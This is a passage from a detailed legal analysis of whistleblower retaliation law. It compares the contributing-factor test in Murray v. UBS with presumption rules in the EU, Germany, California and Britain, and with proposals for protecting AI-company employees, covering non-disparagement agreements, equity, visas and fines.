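The longest fight over the test concerns Trevor Murray, whom UBS hired in 2011 to write research on commercial mortgage-backed securities. Federal rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. He said that two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to write reports that suited their business and told him to clear his articles with them. In December 2011 and January 2012, he complained to his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that this was unethical and illegal. Schumacher told him to write what the business wanted. Around the same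 time, although he had recently given Murray a very good review, Schumacher recommended that UBS remove him from its headcount or move him to the trading desk as an analyst. The desk would not take him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012.

UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) gives a different account. It says that a $2 billion trading loss in London and a weak market had forced the bank to cut costs, and that a senior manager had to eliminate seven positions from Murray's group. It describes Murray's role as "nice to have" and says that Schumacher opposed the cut and proposed the transfer to save Murray's job.

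Murray complained to the Department of Labor and sued after it issued no decision within 180 days. At the trial in 2017, the judge told jurors that Murray's report was a contributing factor if it had "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The jurors sent a note asking whose actions counted as the bank's and whether a person could contribute inactively, for example by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the report had, because of it, affected the decision in any way. The jurors found for Murray at both steps. He was due $903,300, and the judge added about $1.77 million for his legal costs.

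The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told jurors to look for retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in February 2024. Justice Sotomayor took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like animus and found that the statute does not require it. An employer that moves a whistleblower to a worse job because of the report is liable even if it sincerely believes the employee will be happier there. She added that the two steps are already a way to find out what the employer intended, so a separate test of intent would defeat their purpose.

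Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, agreed but wrote separately that intent still matters in that the employee must show the report was one of the employer's reasons. That reading is narrower than the one in *Marano*, where the agency said it had never held the disclosure against the agent. The Court did not choose between the two readings, and it left the Second Circuit free to consider UBS's other objection, to the words "tended to affect in any way".

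A year later, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again by two votes to one. Judge Michael Park, writing for the majority, found two faults in the phrase. "Tended to" might have led jurors to ask whether whistleblowing is the kind of thing that gets people dismissed, rather than whether it had done so here. "Affect in any way" might have led them to count effects on how the dismissal happened, such as a company consulting a lawyer before dismissing someone who has complained. Park held that the whistleblower's report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal.

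Judge Myrna Pérez dissented because she thought no reasonable juror would believe that Murray could win just because his complaint had moved his dismissal from a Friday to a Monday. Neither side had argued at trial that general tendencies or timing were enough, and the disputed phrase was six words in a charge of more than 5,700. Her account of what the jurors understood seems the more realistic one, but the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, so even a small error could matter.

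Neither side had been consistent about the phrase. UBS pointed out that Murray had told the trial judge it misstated the law. The Second Circuit noted that UBS had once proposed the words "affect in any way".

When Murray asked the Supreme Court to step in a second time, his lawyers overstated the verdict. They wrote that a jury had "expressly found" that UBS would not have dismissed him but for his report. The jurors found only that UBS had not proved its defence by clear and convincing evidence, and jurors who thought it 60 per cent likely that the bank would have dismissed him anyway could have reached the same finding. For the same reason, the Second Circuit majority refused to treat the bank's failure to prove its defence as proof that Murray's report had contributed to his dismissal.

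The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025 without giving reasons, according to SCOTUSblog. Murray therefore faced a new trial nearly fourteen years after UBS dismissed him. His lawyer, Robert Herbst, said they were "disappointed but no less dedicated to obtaining justice", according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025).

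### What the ruling leaves unsettled

The difference between "tended to affect" and "helped cause" can decide a case. In the engineer's case, there was a 15 per cent chance that her report played a part without changing the result. Suppose its only effect in that event was to delay her dismissal while the company's lawyers reviewed her complaint. On a literal reading of *Marano*, the delay counts, so the chance that her report was a contributing factor is 60 per cent at the first step, and she wins. Under the Second Circuit's definition, only the 45 per cent chance that the report was decisive counts, and she loses before the company has to prove anything.

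The ruling's reach is uncertain. UBS told the Supreme Court that the ruling concerned only jury instructions, and that lawyers and judges could go on using the old phrase as shorthand. The bank estimated that there are perhaps ten jury trials a year under these laws. But the Second Circuit doubted in a footnote that the phrase was correct "in any sense" under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A trial judge in New York who read that footnote would probably hesitate to use the phrase even when deciding whether a case should reach a jury.

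The law is even less clear under the other statutes that borrow section 42121(b). The Second Circuit relied partly on the words "because of" in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and partly on the ordinary meaning of "contributing". The first argument might not apply in a railway or trucking case, but the second would. The footnote left open whether the older definition is right under other statutes. Anand and colleagues replied that a phrase in one section cannot change its meaning depending on which law refers to it.

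They counted eight federal appeals courts that apply the *Marano* definition to section 42121(b), and two more that apply it to similar laws. An *Amicus Brief* (2025) that urged the justices to take the case put the split at five to one. UBS put it at one to zero, arguing that no other appeals court had ruled on the phrase as a jury instruction. At least two courts have kept the phrase since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision. Murray's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025) cites 2025 rulings by the Fourth Circuit and by a larger-than-usual panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. An engineer in San Francisco with a claim under one of these laws could therefore expect the broader definition, while a colleague in the New York office might not get it.

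The Department of Labor, which hears many of these claims first, also uses the broader definition. An employee or employer who loses there may appeal either where the violation took place or where the employee lived, so the case of an analyst who works in Manhattan and lives in New Jersey could go to either of two courts. Murray's lawyers warned that this would encourage each side to hurry to file in the court it prefers.

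The other open question is whether an employee can prove contribution by showing only that the employer knew of the report and acted soon afterwards. Murray's lawyers argued that most appeals courts allow this and that the Second Circuit had now ruled it out. UBS answered that the court had mentioned timing only in passing, and that the Fifth and Eighth Circuits require more than timing.

Congress added the sentence about knowledge and timing to the 1989 Act in 1994, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Murray's lawyers were therefore mistaken when they said that Congress put it in the original Act because that law was the first to use the test and needed an example. The sentence was already in the law when Congress drafted section 42121(b) in 2000 and left it out, which helps UBS a little. But the sponsors of the 1989 Act had already described knowledge and timing as one way of proving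 contribution, so the idea was part of the test from the beginning.

[Not yet written, for want of a source: California Labor Code 1102.6 and *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), and the National Whistleblower Center's position.]

### Why supporters put the burden on employers

The sponsors of the 1989 Act wrote that employers control "most of the cards", as the engineer's company does. The company has a reason to produce its records if it has to prove its case, but it benefits from missing records if she has to prove hers.

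The need to make the company open its files is a good argument for shifting the burden of persuasion, but it does not explain why the employer should have to meet a higher standard than the employee. Requiring the company to prove its defence by a preponderance of the evidence would also make it open its files. The case for clear and convincing evidence has to rest on the harm done when people keep quiet.

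In *Marano*, Clevenger wrote that employees who fear punishment have an obvious reason not to disclose wrongdoing, and that the main purpose of the 1989 Act was to remove that reason. The sponsors thought whistleblowing should never contribute "in any way" to an adverse action. Anand and colleagues cite statements supporting the broad definition from four members of Congress: Levin, Senators Charles Grassley and David Pryor, and Representative Patricia Schroeder.

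The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed a brief supporting Murray in the Second Circuit in 2021. Murray's lawyers used the brief's figure that the court handles 21.5 per cent of all Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, and predicted that fewer people would come forward under the court's new definition. They offered no evidence for this prediction, which assumes that employees know the definition or take advice from someone who does.

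### Whether almost any report contributes

Employers object that the first step excludes hardly anyone, because a report nearly always affects how a company treats the person who made it, if only by making managers more careful. UBS gave two examples from Murray's trial. A human resources manager had testified that the bank would probably delay dismissing someone who had complained until it had investigated. And by the bank's account, Schumacher had responded to the complaint by trying to find Murray another job. A juror who took "affect in any way" literally could have held both responses against the bank, although the first would delay a dismissal and the second might have prevented Murray's.

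The objection is stronger at a frontier AI company than at a bank. People who test models for dangerous abilities write up problems as part of their job, so nearly every dismissal of such a person will follow a warning that a manager has read. Suppose an evaluator reports that her team's tests are worthless, and the company agrees and closes the team. Her report clearly contributed to her losing her job, even though the company responded to it as she might have hoped.

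Anand and colleagues accept that the first step is easy and rely on the second to protect employers. They think the employer in the bank's lost-client example would probably win at the second step, because it would have cut the job whatever had driven the client away. The AI company is protected in the same way if it can show that it would have closed the team even if someone else had told it about the problem. *Marano* does not rule this out, and the sponsors of the 1989 Act said that the Act would not protect wrongdoers merely because they had once blown the whistle.

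The second step protects employers who can prove they did nothing wrong, but it helps less if they kept poor records, and it does little to reduce the expense of a trial. The Second Circuit's definition would spare employers some of that expense by screening out claims in which the report affected only the timing or manner of a dismissal. But if courts went further and required the report to be one of the employer's conscious reasons, as Alito suggests in his opinion, employees would again have to prove what was in a manager's mind. Murray's lawyers argued that this would bring back the "motivating factor" standard that Congress rejected in 1989.

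Courts have another way to keep the first step from becoming automatic. According to Murray's lawyers, the Eighth Circuit normally accepts the employer's knowledge of the report and the timing of the discipline as proof that the report contributed to it, but not if an event in between independently justified the discipline. If the engineer shared the document after she made her report, the company could argue that the sharing broke the link between the report and the discipline. Her best reply would again be the warnings her colleagues received.

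## The case for presuming retaliation

Some campaigners think employees still have to prove too much at the first step of the contributing-factor test, since their employers hold most of the evidence. The California Coalition for Worker Power, which sponsored a state bill on retaliation in 2023, complained that employers stall investigations because they know workers lack the evidence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023). A presumption of retaliation makes the employer explain itself first. How much the presumption helps depends on what the employer then has to prove, which varies widely among the laws that use one.

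### The European Union's rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in every member state, makes it unusually easy for an employee to shift the burden of proof. Under Article 21(5), she has to establish that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the EU's term for an adverse action. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The presumption has no time limit.

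An earlier draft set a higher bar for employees, requiring them to offer reasonable grounds for believing that retaliation had occurred, according to *Burdens of Proof* (2018), a brief by the Whistleblowing International Network. Virginie Rozière, who led the European Parliament's work on the draft, recommended that a protected report followed by discriminatory treatment should be enough, and the final text comes close to that.

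The weak point is the phrase "duly justified grounds". The engineer did share a document with someone who had no clearance, so her employer can offer a justification whatever its motive was. Recital 93, in the Directive's explanatory preamble, supports a tougher rule, under which the employer must show that its action was "not linked in any way to the reporting". WIN's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* urges national legislators to follow the recital. WIN fears that employers who only have to show a justification will look for sham ones.

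WIN's proposal conflates two tests, however. In one place it would require the employer to prove the same-action defence, that it would have made the same decision without the report, and in another to prove that the report did not affect the decision. On the figures used earlier, there is a 55 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway, but only a 40 per cent chance that her report played no part. If the standard of proof were a preponderance of the evidence, the company would win under the first test but lose under the second.

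A strict no-link rule would therefore protect some employees who would have been treated the same way if they had not reported. Defenders of but-for causation argue that reporting a concern should not give someone extra job security, which is a serious objection to this rule.

### What German courts accept as rebuttal

Germany copied the presumption into its whistleblower law, and its highest labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, ruled on it in *2 AZR 51/25* (2025). The claimant sold medicines to pharmacies. On 5 September 2023 his supervisor signed a consent form in place of a pharmacist, and that evening emailed the personnel department to ask for the claimant's dismissal. The claimant reported the signature three days later. The company dismissed him on 27 September, during his first six months of employment, when a German employer normally needs no reason.

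The court held that an employee only has to assert, without giving details, that the report caused the dismissal. He must still prove the other elements of his claim, such as that he made the report. In light of recital 93, the court also held that an employer's grounds are "duly justified" only if they had no connection with the report.

The salesman still lost, because the email came before his report. He argued that the supervisor knew he would report the signature and had acted first, but the court said the law protects only people who have already made a report. California's general whistleblower law is broader on this point. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code also forbids retaliation against someone because the employer believes that the person "may disclose" information.

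Two weeks earlier, a lower court in Koblenz had been much easier on employers. Loschelder's *Hinweisgeberschutz in der Probezeit* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes the case of a complaints manager who had reported a suspected breach of EU cosmetics rules. Her employer dismissed her 94 days later, after a probation review rated her not yet suitable in four of five areas. The judges wanted objective facts to support her claim of retaliation. They also thought an employer need only prove that it had acted "primarily" for other reasons. In their view, requiring proof that the dismissal had no link to the report would make the presumption impossible to rebut in practice.

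The Bundesarbeitsgericht is the higher court, and its reasoning contradicts Koblenz on both points. But an email written before the report made the case before it easy to decide, and it expressly left open how to treat an employer with several motives. The engineer's company has no such email and may have had several motives, a situation the German court has yet to rule on.

### California's 90 days

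The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) creates a presumption "in favor of the employee's claim" if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected activity. It took effect on 1 January 2024. Governor Gray Davis had vetoed a similar bill about two decades earlier.

Supporters pointed out that workers seldom won retaliation cases before the state Labor Commissioner. In 2021 the office decided 9 of 237 completed cases (under 4 per cent) in the worker's favour and dismissed the rest for lack of evidence, according to CalMatters' *Reduce retaliation against workers*. The figure does not show how many of the workers who lost had suffered retaliation but could not prove it.

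Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, who wrote the bill, said that employers would have to prove a legitimate reason for what they did. The committee's analysis begins with the same description but goes on to describe a much lighter burden on them. An employee would need to show only that the employer knew of her protected activity and took adverse action within the 90 days. The employer could then meet its burden of production by "articulating a legitimate reason", and the employee would have to show that the reason was a pretext. Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law* gives employers the same account.

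On that reading, SB 497 satisfies the first step of the pretext test for an employee, but she must still meet the hardest one. The committee gave the example of a worker caught stealing the day after she asserts her right to equal pay. It wrote that her employer could dismiss her without hesitation because the theft would easily refute the presumption. The engineer's company would make much the same argument about her document, and she would then have to prove pretext.

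The enacted text does not state how much evidence an employer needs to rebut the presumption. A judge could give more weight to the author's statement and require the employer to persuade the court, but the committee's fuller explanation will make that harder to argue.

### Whether SB 497 covers reports under SB 53

The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, and section 1197.5 has a parallel one for equal pay claims. Section 1102.5 has none, although the committee wrote that it already did. The bill reprints section 1102.5 in full, and the text contains no presumption. The California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* also lists the presumption only under section 98.6.

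Employees who report illegal conduct can still use the presumption indirectly. Section 98.6 forbids retaliation for conduct described in "Chapter 5 (commencing with Section 1101)", which includes section 1102.5. An employee can therefore bring claims under both sections. For the section 1102.5 claim, the committee says the employer must prove the same-action defence by clear and convincing evidence. It is unclear from the text whether a judge may apply the presumption in one claim to the other.

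SB 53's own protection is in section 1107.1, which is part of a new Chapter 5.1, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) shows. Section 98.6 does not name that chapter. The text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw sets out the contributing-factor test and has no 90-day presumption. On the most natural reading, then, SB 497 does not apply to a claim under section 1107.1.

An employee could argue otherwise, because section 98.6 also forbids retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded them". The committee cites a 2004 appeal ruling that this phrase means rights under the Labor Code, which now include those in section 1107.1. But the sentence just before the presumption, which grants reinstatement and lost wages, omits the phrase. The mention of Chapter 5 by name also suggests that the legislature did not mean to include every other chapter.

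LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53, such as a large company's failure to follow its published safety framework. That employee can claim the presumption, but a colleague who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law has to rely on section 1107.1 and probably cannot. The engineer is in the weaker position because the evaluation her colleagues skipped was required only by an internal rule, not by a framework the company had to publish.

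She loses less than it seems, because she can still use the contributing-factor test in section 1107.1. Most employees in her position would do better under that test than with a presumption the employer can rebut just by stating a reason.

### Britain's two tests

British law also makes the employer explain its actions, but it treats dismissal differently from lesser harms. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, if an employee accuses an employer of a detriment short of dismissal, the employer must show its reason for acting. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that the employer is liable if the report "materially influenced" its treatment of the employee, meaning the influence was more than trivial.

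The nurses in *Fecitt* had reported a colleague for exaggerating his qualifications. Relations at their walk-in centre broke down, and managers moved two of the nurses and stopped giving shifts to a third. The court accepted that the managers had acted to repair a dysfunctional workplace and not because of the reports. An employer meets its burden of proof if the tribunal believes its reason and accepts it as the full explanation. In *Marano*, by contrast, a report counted as a contributing factor even though it had only set off the events that led to a transfer.

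For a dismissal claim, the report must be the only or principal reason, a stricter test than but-for causation. Suppose the engineer's company would not have dismissed her for either the document or the report alone, and the document weighed more heavily. She would win under *Nassar* because her report was a but-for cause, but she would lose in Britain because it was not the principal reason. If the company had demoted her for the same mixture of reasons, the material-influence test would apply and she should win. The Court of Appeal acknowledged this anomaly, which comes from fitting whistleblowing into the general law of unfair dismissal. An employee who has not worked long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal must also prove the principal reason herself, which is a serious disadvantage in an industry where many people are new to their jobs.

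### The proposal for the federal bill

In July 2026 two non-profit groups, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), proposed adding a 90-day presumption of retaliation to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call the bill's contributing-factor test best practice but argue that causation can be hard to prove even when the adverse action comes soon after the report. They add that the best laws elsewhere shift the burden to the employer without requiring any evidence that the report contributed to the action. Their draft would presume, unless the employer rebuts it, that an adverse action within 90 days of the report "was taken because of the protected activity".

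They describe this as replicating SB 497, but the federal presumption would work differently. In California, at least on the committee's account, the presumption is followed by the pretext test, whereas in the federal bill it would be followed by the same-action defence, which the company has to prove. For anyone dismissed within the window, the federal presumption would also largely end the argument over whether knowledge and timing are enough at the first step.

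Like SB 497, the draft omits the standard for rebuttal. One employee in the earlier table made a report that had a 55 per cent chance of playing no part in her dismissal, a 5 per cent chance of playing a part without making a difference and a 40 per cent chance of being decisive. Under the bill as it stands, she loses at the first step. With the presumption, she still loses if the company can rebut it by producing some evidence, or by a preponderance of the evidence, since 55 per cent meets that standard. She wins only if the company must disprove the link by clear and convincing evidence, because it could not prove to that standard either that her report played no part or that it would have dismissed her anyway.

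The drafting has another flaw, copied from California. The presumption applies when an employer takes an action "prohibited under" the section, but an action is prohibited only if it was retaliatory, which is the point in dispute. Courts would probably read the phrase to cover any dismissal, demotion or similar harm, but Congress could state that explicitly.

### The engineer on day 42 and day 120

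The lab dismissed the engineer on day 42. The table compares that with a dismissal on day 120 and assumes that the law protects her warning in both cases.

| Rule | Dismissal on day 42 | Dismissal on day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive, as the German court reads it | The company must prove that the dismissal had no link to her report | The same |
| California, section 98.6 | The law presumes a link; the company gives its reason; she must prove pretext | She must show a link herself, then prove pretext |
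| SB 53, section 1107.1 | She must prove that her report contributed; the company must then prove the same-action defence | The same, but the timing helps her less |
| UK law on dismissal | She wins only if her report was the principal reason | The same, but the timing helps her less |
| Proposed federal presumption | The law presumes a link; the company must rebut it or prove the same-action defence | She must prove that her report contributed; the company must then prove the same-action defence |

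The extra 78 days change the legal steps only under the two rules with a time window. Even under those rules, the delay hurts the engineer less than it would most people, because her best evidence, the lighter treatment of her colleagues, does not weaken with time. An employee whose only evidence is timing has almost no case left from day 91. The complaints manager in Koblenz, dismissed on day 94, would have missed California's window by four days.

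### Waiting, and reporting for cover

An employer that knows about the window can wait for it to close. Waiting is harder to justify after a security breach. If the engineer's company discovered the shared document on day 42 and dismissed her on day 91, it would have to explain why it let an employee it considered a risk keep her access for seven weeks. A poor review, a smaller equity grant or a transfer to duller work is much easier to postpone. The EU rule has no window, so employers gain nothing by waiting, but they remain under a presumption indefinitely. A count of dismissals by days since the report would show whether employers in California do wait, but neither side offered one when the Senate committee considered SB 497.

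The California Chamber of Commerce made the opposite complaint, that 90 days is too long. It told the committee that courts already consider timing and have sometimes found a three-month gap too long to suggest retaliation. Courts have also discounted shorter gaps when the employee received a raise or promotion in between. The presumption would apply even then, it argued, and let weak claims go forward. This is a fair criticism of a fixed number of days, but an employer that promoted someone after her report can easily produce the evidence.

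Justice Kennedy's worry about employees who complain to forestall a dismissal has come up in Germany too. The drug company accused its salesman of trying to flee into whistleblower protection. AuA's *Kündigung und „Flucht ins Whistleblowing“* (2025), a trade journal's account of the earlier appeal ruling, took its headline from that idea. The Koblenz court worried that employees might note down their employer's misconduct and keep the notes until it suited them to use them. Both employers won with documents. One had the supervisor's email, and the other had a detailed written appraisal and criticisms that the personnel department had known about before the report.

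Relying on such records rewards a manager who sees a report coming and acts first, as the salesman said his supervisor did. A presumption that starts with the report doesn't cover what the manager did before it. A ban on retaliating against people who might report, like the one in section 1102.5, at least gives them a legal claim.

The objection that employees could use reports as cover against dismissal is stronger for frontier AI companies. Each protected report opens a 90-day window in which a dismissal is presumed to be retaliation. If the law protected every warning that evaluators write as part of their job, some evaluators would always be within that window. Under California's version, a company that dismissed one would have to do little more than state its reason. Under a federal version with a high standard for rebuttal, it would need good records on all its safety staff, including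 those who had never accused it of anything.

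## The case that other protections matter more than the test

A presumption of retaliation, like any rule on causation, takes effect only after an employee has spoken, suffered for it and brought a claim. The groups that want to add the 90-day presumption to the federal AI bill focus mostly on other issues. Gitau and colleagues propose twelve amendments, and only one concerns causation. In August 2026, three of them listed what they saw as the remaining gaps in the AI whistleblower bills before Congress, and did not include the burden of proof. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the bills "help only after someone has already spoken" and do nothing for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak.

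They were complaining about confidentiality agreements, but the point applies equally to causation. None of these writers wants a harder test for employees. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend the contributing-factor test alongside measures on equity, visas, arbitration, interim relief, reporting channels and fines. It is still unclear which of these measures determine whether staff report concerns at all.

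### Agreements that keep staff quiet

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said it was clear that refusing would mean losing his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, in 60 days. That equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Willison, wrote that people who signed violated the agreement if they even acknowledged that it existed.

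Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the threat to do so, though Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested otherwise. OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, unless it also bound the company.

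No causation rule would have helped Kokotajlo. OpenAI had not dismissed him, and nobody needed to prove why he stood to lose the equity, because the company's documents stated the reason. His case is good evidence that contracts and money can silence people whom a better burden of proof would not help. But it is one case, and he got the money back because of press coverage. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so another AI company could still propose similar terms.

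A legislature can make such agreements unenforceable, or it can punish companies for using them. The federal bill takes the milder approach. Like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it says that no contract can waive the rights it creates. Bullock and Arnold think this "clearly resolves" the problem. Sayidali and colleagues disagree, because an employee may not know that her agreement is void, or may fear a lawsuit that the company would eventually lose. Bullock and Arnold accept that the threat of a lawsuit deters people, so the disagreement is about how many employees would hear about the new law and trust it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* suggests that a news story about a new statute might be enough to prompt some people to report.

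Securities law already penalizes confidentiality agreements that impede reporting. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from telling the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?* notes that the rule does not require intent to impede. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad".

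Sayidali and colleagues want an AI version of the SEC rule against agreements that impede whistleblowing. They report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. That record, more than a decade after the Dodd-Frank Act, also suggests that fines have not ended the practice. The rule covers only securities violations, so it would not help an engineer who wants to report a skipped evaluation. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements in July 2024, and nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted.

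The same writers say the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) supports a weaker claim. GAO interviewed specialists at six organisations, including Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project. Most said that overly restrictive or unclear agreements can discourage disclosures, but GAO did not measure how many people had kept quiet. Most also named fear of retaliation, and the interviews don't show which matters more. GAO's findings on enforcement are firmer. Of the four federal agencies it studied, only the SEC acts against restrictive agreements themselves. OSHA acts only when an employer uses one to retaliate, although it refuses to approve settlements that bar future reports to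 the government.

California has gone further than the federal bill would. An early draft of SB 53 banned company policies that prevented whistleblowing but did not mention contracts, and LawAI warned that individual confidentiality agreements would probably not be covered. The final text, as printed by FindLaw, forbids a frontier developer to "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A vague agreement that only frightens people may not "prevent" a disclosure, though the SEC's word, "impede", would probably cover it. Outside evaluators lack even this protection because, as Ganz and Koch say in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, legislators cut them from the bill at the last minute.

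AI companies do have secrets worth keeping. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the *Right to Warn* letter, saying that disclosing confidential information from frontier labs "can be outright dangerous". The letter asked for protection for employees who go public after other routes fail, whereas a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17 would protect only reports to a regulator.

Even a confidential report to a regulator can expose an employee to a lawsuit over trade secrets. LawAI explains that federal law gives her immunity if she discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if she does so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gave the government evidence of a dangerous but lawful lapse could not count on that immunity, even if she could easily prove retaliation. Ganz and Koch would extend immunity to all protected disclosures.

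### Equity and back pay

Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity, according to Gitau and colleagues. Equity vests in stages, and staff at private companies often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. An employer can therefore use several years' pay as leverage over someone it has not dismissed.

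The federal bill would give a successful employee twice her back pay, with interest, but it does not mention equity. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages. Other courts have awarded the value of lost options as damages, but the bill would not double damages, and judges have called such losses speculative. Even the campaigners differ on how uncertain recovery would be. Ganz and Koch think an employee would probably recover lost equity, while Gitau and colleagues, whose paper came out the same month and shares two authors with Ganz and Koch's, call the case law on unvested equity "thin and contested".

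Suppose the engineer earns the Anthropic median, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year. If back pay includes equity, doubling it gives her about $1.1 million. If it covers only salary, doubling it gives her $557,000, the same as she would have earned by staying. The National Whistleblower Center says double back pay serves a similar purpose to punitive damages, but for an employee paid half in shares, it might only replace the shares.

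Gitau and colleagues imply that remedies without equity cover only 20 to 30 per cent of the harm. They give no source, and by their own figures salary makes up 43 to 56 per cent of an engineer's pay. The 20 to 30 per cent estimate is plausible for someone who also loses a large block of unvested shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, was about to receive equity worth close to $1 million, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his account. OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

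### Visas and interim reinstatement

Many staff at frontier AI companies hold visas, such as the H-1B, that depend on their employer's sponsorship. If the company dismisses them, they may have to leave the country, and a court victory would come too late to prevent that. Without another right to remain, few visa holders could stay for even a fraction of Trevor Murray's fourteen-year dispute with UBS.

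The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose would make it retaliation to withdraw or fail to renew a visa petition in response to a protected report. An employee who made a credible showing of this to the Department of Homeland Security would get permission to work and up to two years' protection from removal, renewable while her complaint was pending. In their guide, Ganz and Koch would instead grant temporary status if there is reasonable cause to believe the reported conduct occurred. That test would suit an engineer who can prove her colleagues skipped an evaluation, but not one who was reasonably mistaken, even though whistleblower laws usually protect such employees. Neither paper estimates how many AI staff hold such visas or whether they report concerns less often than their colleagues.

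Interim reinstatement, a court order that gives an employee her job back while the case continues, could protect her visa, salary and vesting shares. Employees can seek such orders under SB 53, but the federal bill does not provide for them. Gitau and colleagues propose copying a California procedure that lets the state Labor Commissioner ask a court for a temporary order if the Commissioner finds reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law. An employee can meet that standard more easily than she can win at trial.

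The engineer's company could fairly object to restoring file access to someone it had dismissed for a security breach. A judge might instead order the company to keep her on the payroll without access. That would probably protect her shares and her right to stay, but she could not go back to checking the company's models.

### Forced arbitration

Some employers make staff agree in advance to take any dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. AIWI calls this a common tool for keeping corporate misconduct private. The federal bill would let employees go to the Department of Labor or to court despite such an agreement, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already has a similar rule.

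An arbitrator can apply the contributing-factor test as a jury can, so arbitration need not change what the employee has to prove. The campaigners offer no figures on whether arbitrators favour employers in whistleblower cases. Their better argument is that arbitration is private, so if an employee wins, her colleagues may never learn that the law protected her.

### Anonymous channels

An employer has to know who made a report to single that person out. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the employee monthly updates and inform the board every quarter. But it does not forbid companies from trying to identify the employee, and LawAI thinks they will often be able to. In the engineer's case, perhaps a handful of people knew about the skipped evaluation.

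Anonymity could also weaken an employee's retaliation claim if the company identified her. She can easily show that the company knew of her report if she told her manager, but this is hard to show if she sent an anonymous message. She may use the SB 53 channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief.

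GAO's specialists said employees have to trust a channel before they will use it. Some pointed out that employers can monitor messages at work, and one said that some organisations staff their channels with a known retaliator. OpenAI had an anonymous hotline from April 2024, but it evidently fell short of what the *Right to Warn* signatories wanted. Two months later they asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process that would also reach regulators and an independent organisation.

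### Fines

California's civil penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee, according to the text of section 1102.5 on FindLaw. That is less than a week's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold above which SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large, takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. Other violations of SB 53 can carry penalties of up to $1 million. The $10,000 penalty is for violations "of this section", meaning section 1102.5, so an employee who can sue only under section 1107.1 might not receive it.

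LawAI acknowledges that the damages an employee can win are a bigger deterrent than the fine. Gitau and colleagues would add federal fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with prison terms for the managers responsible.

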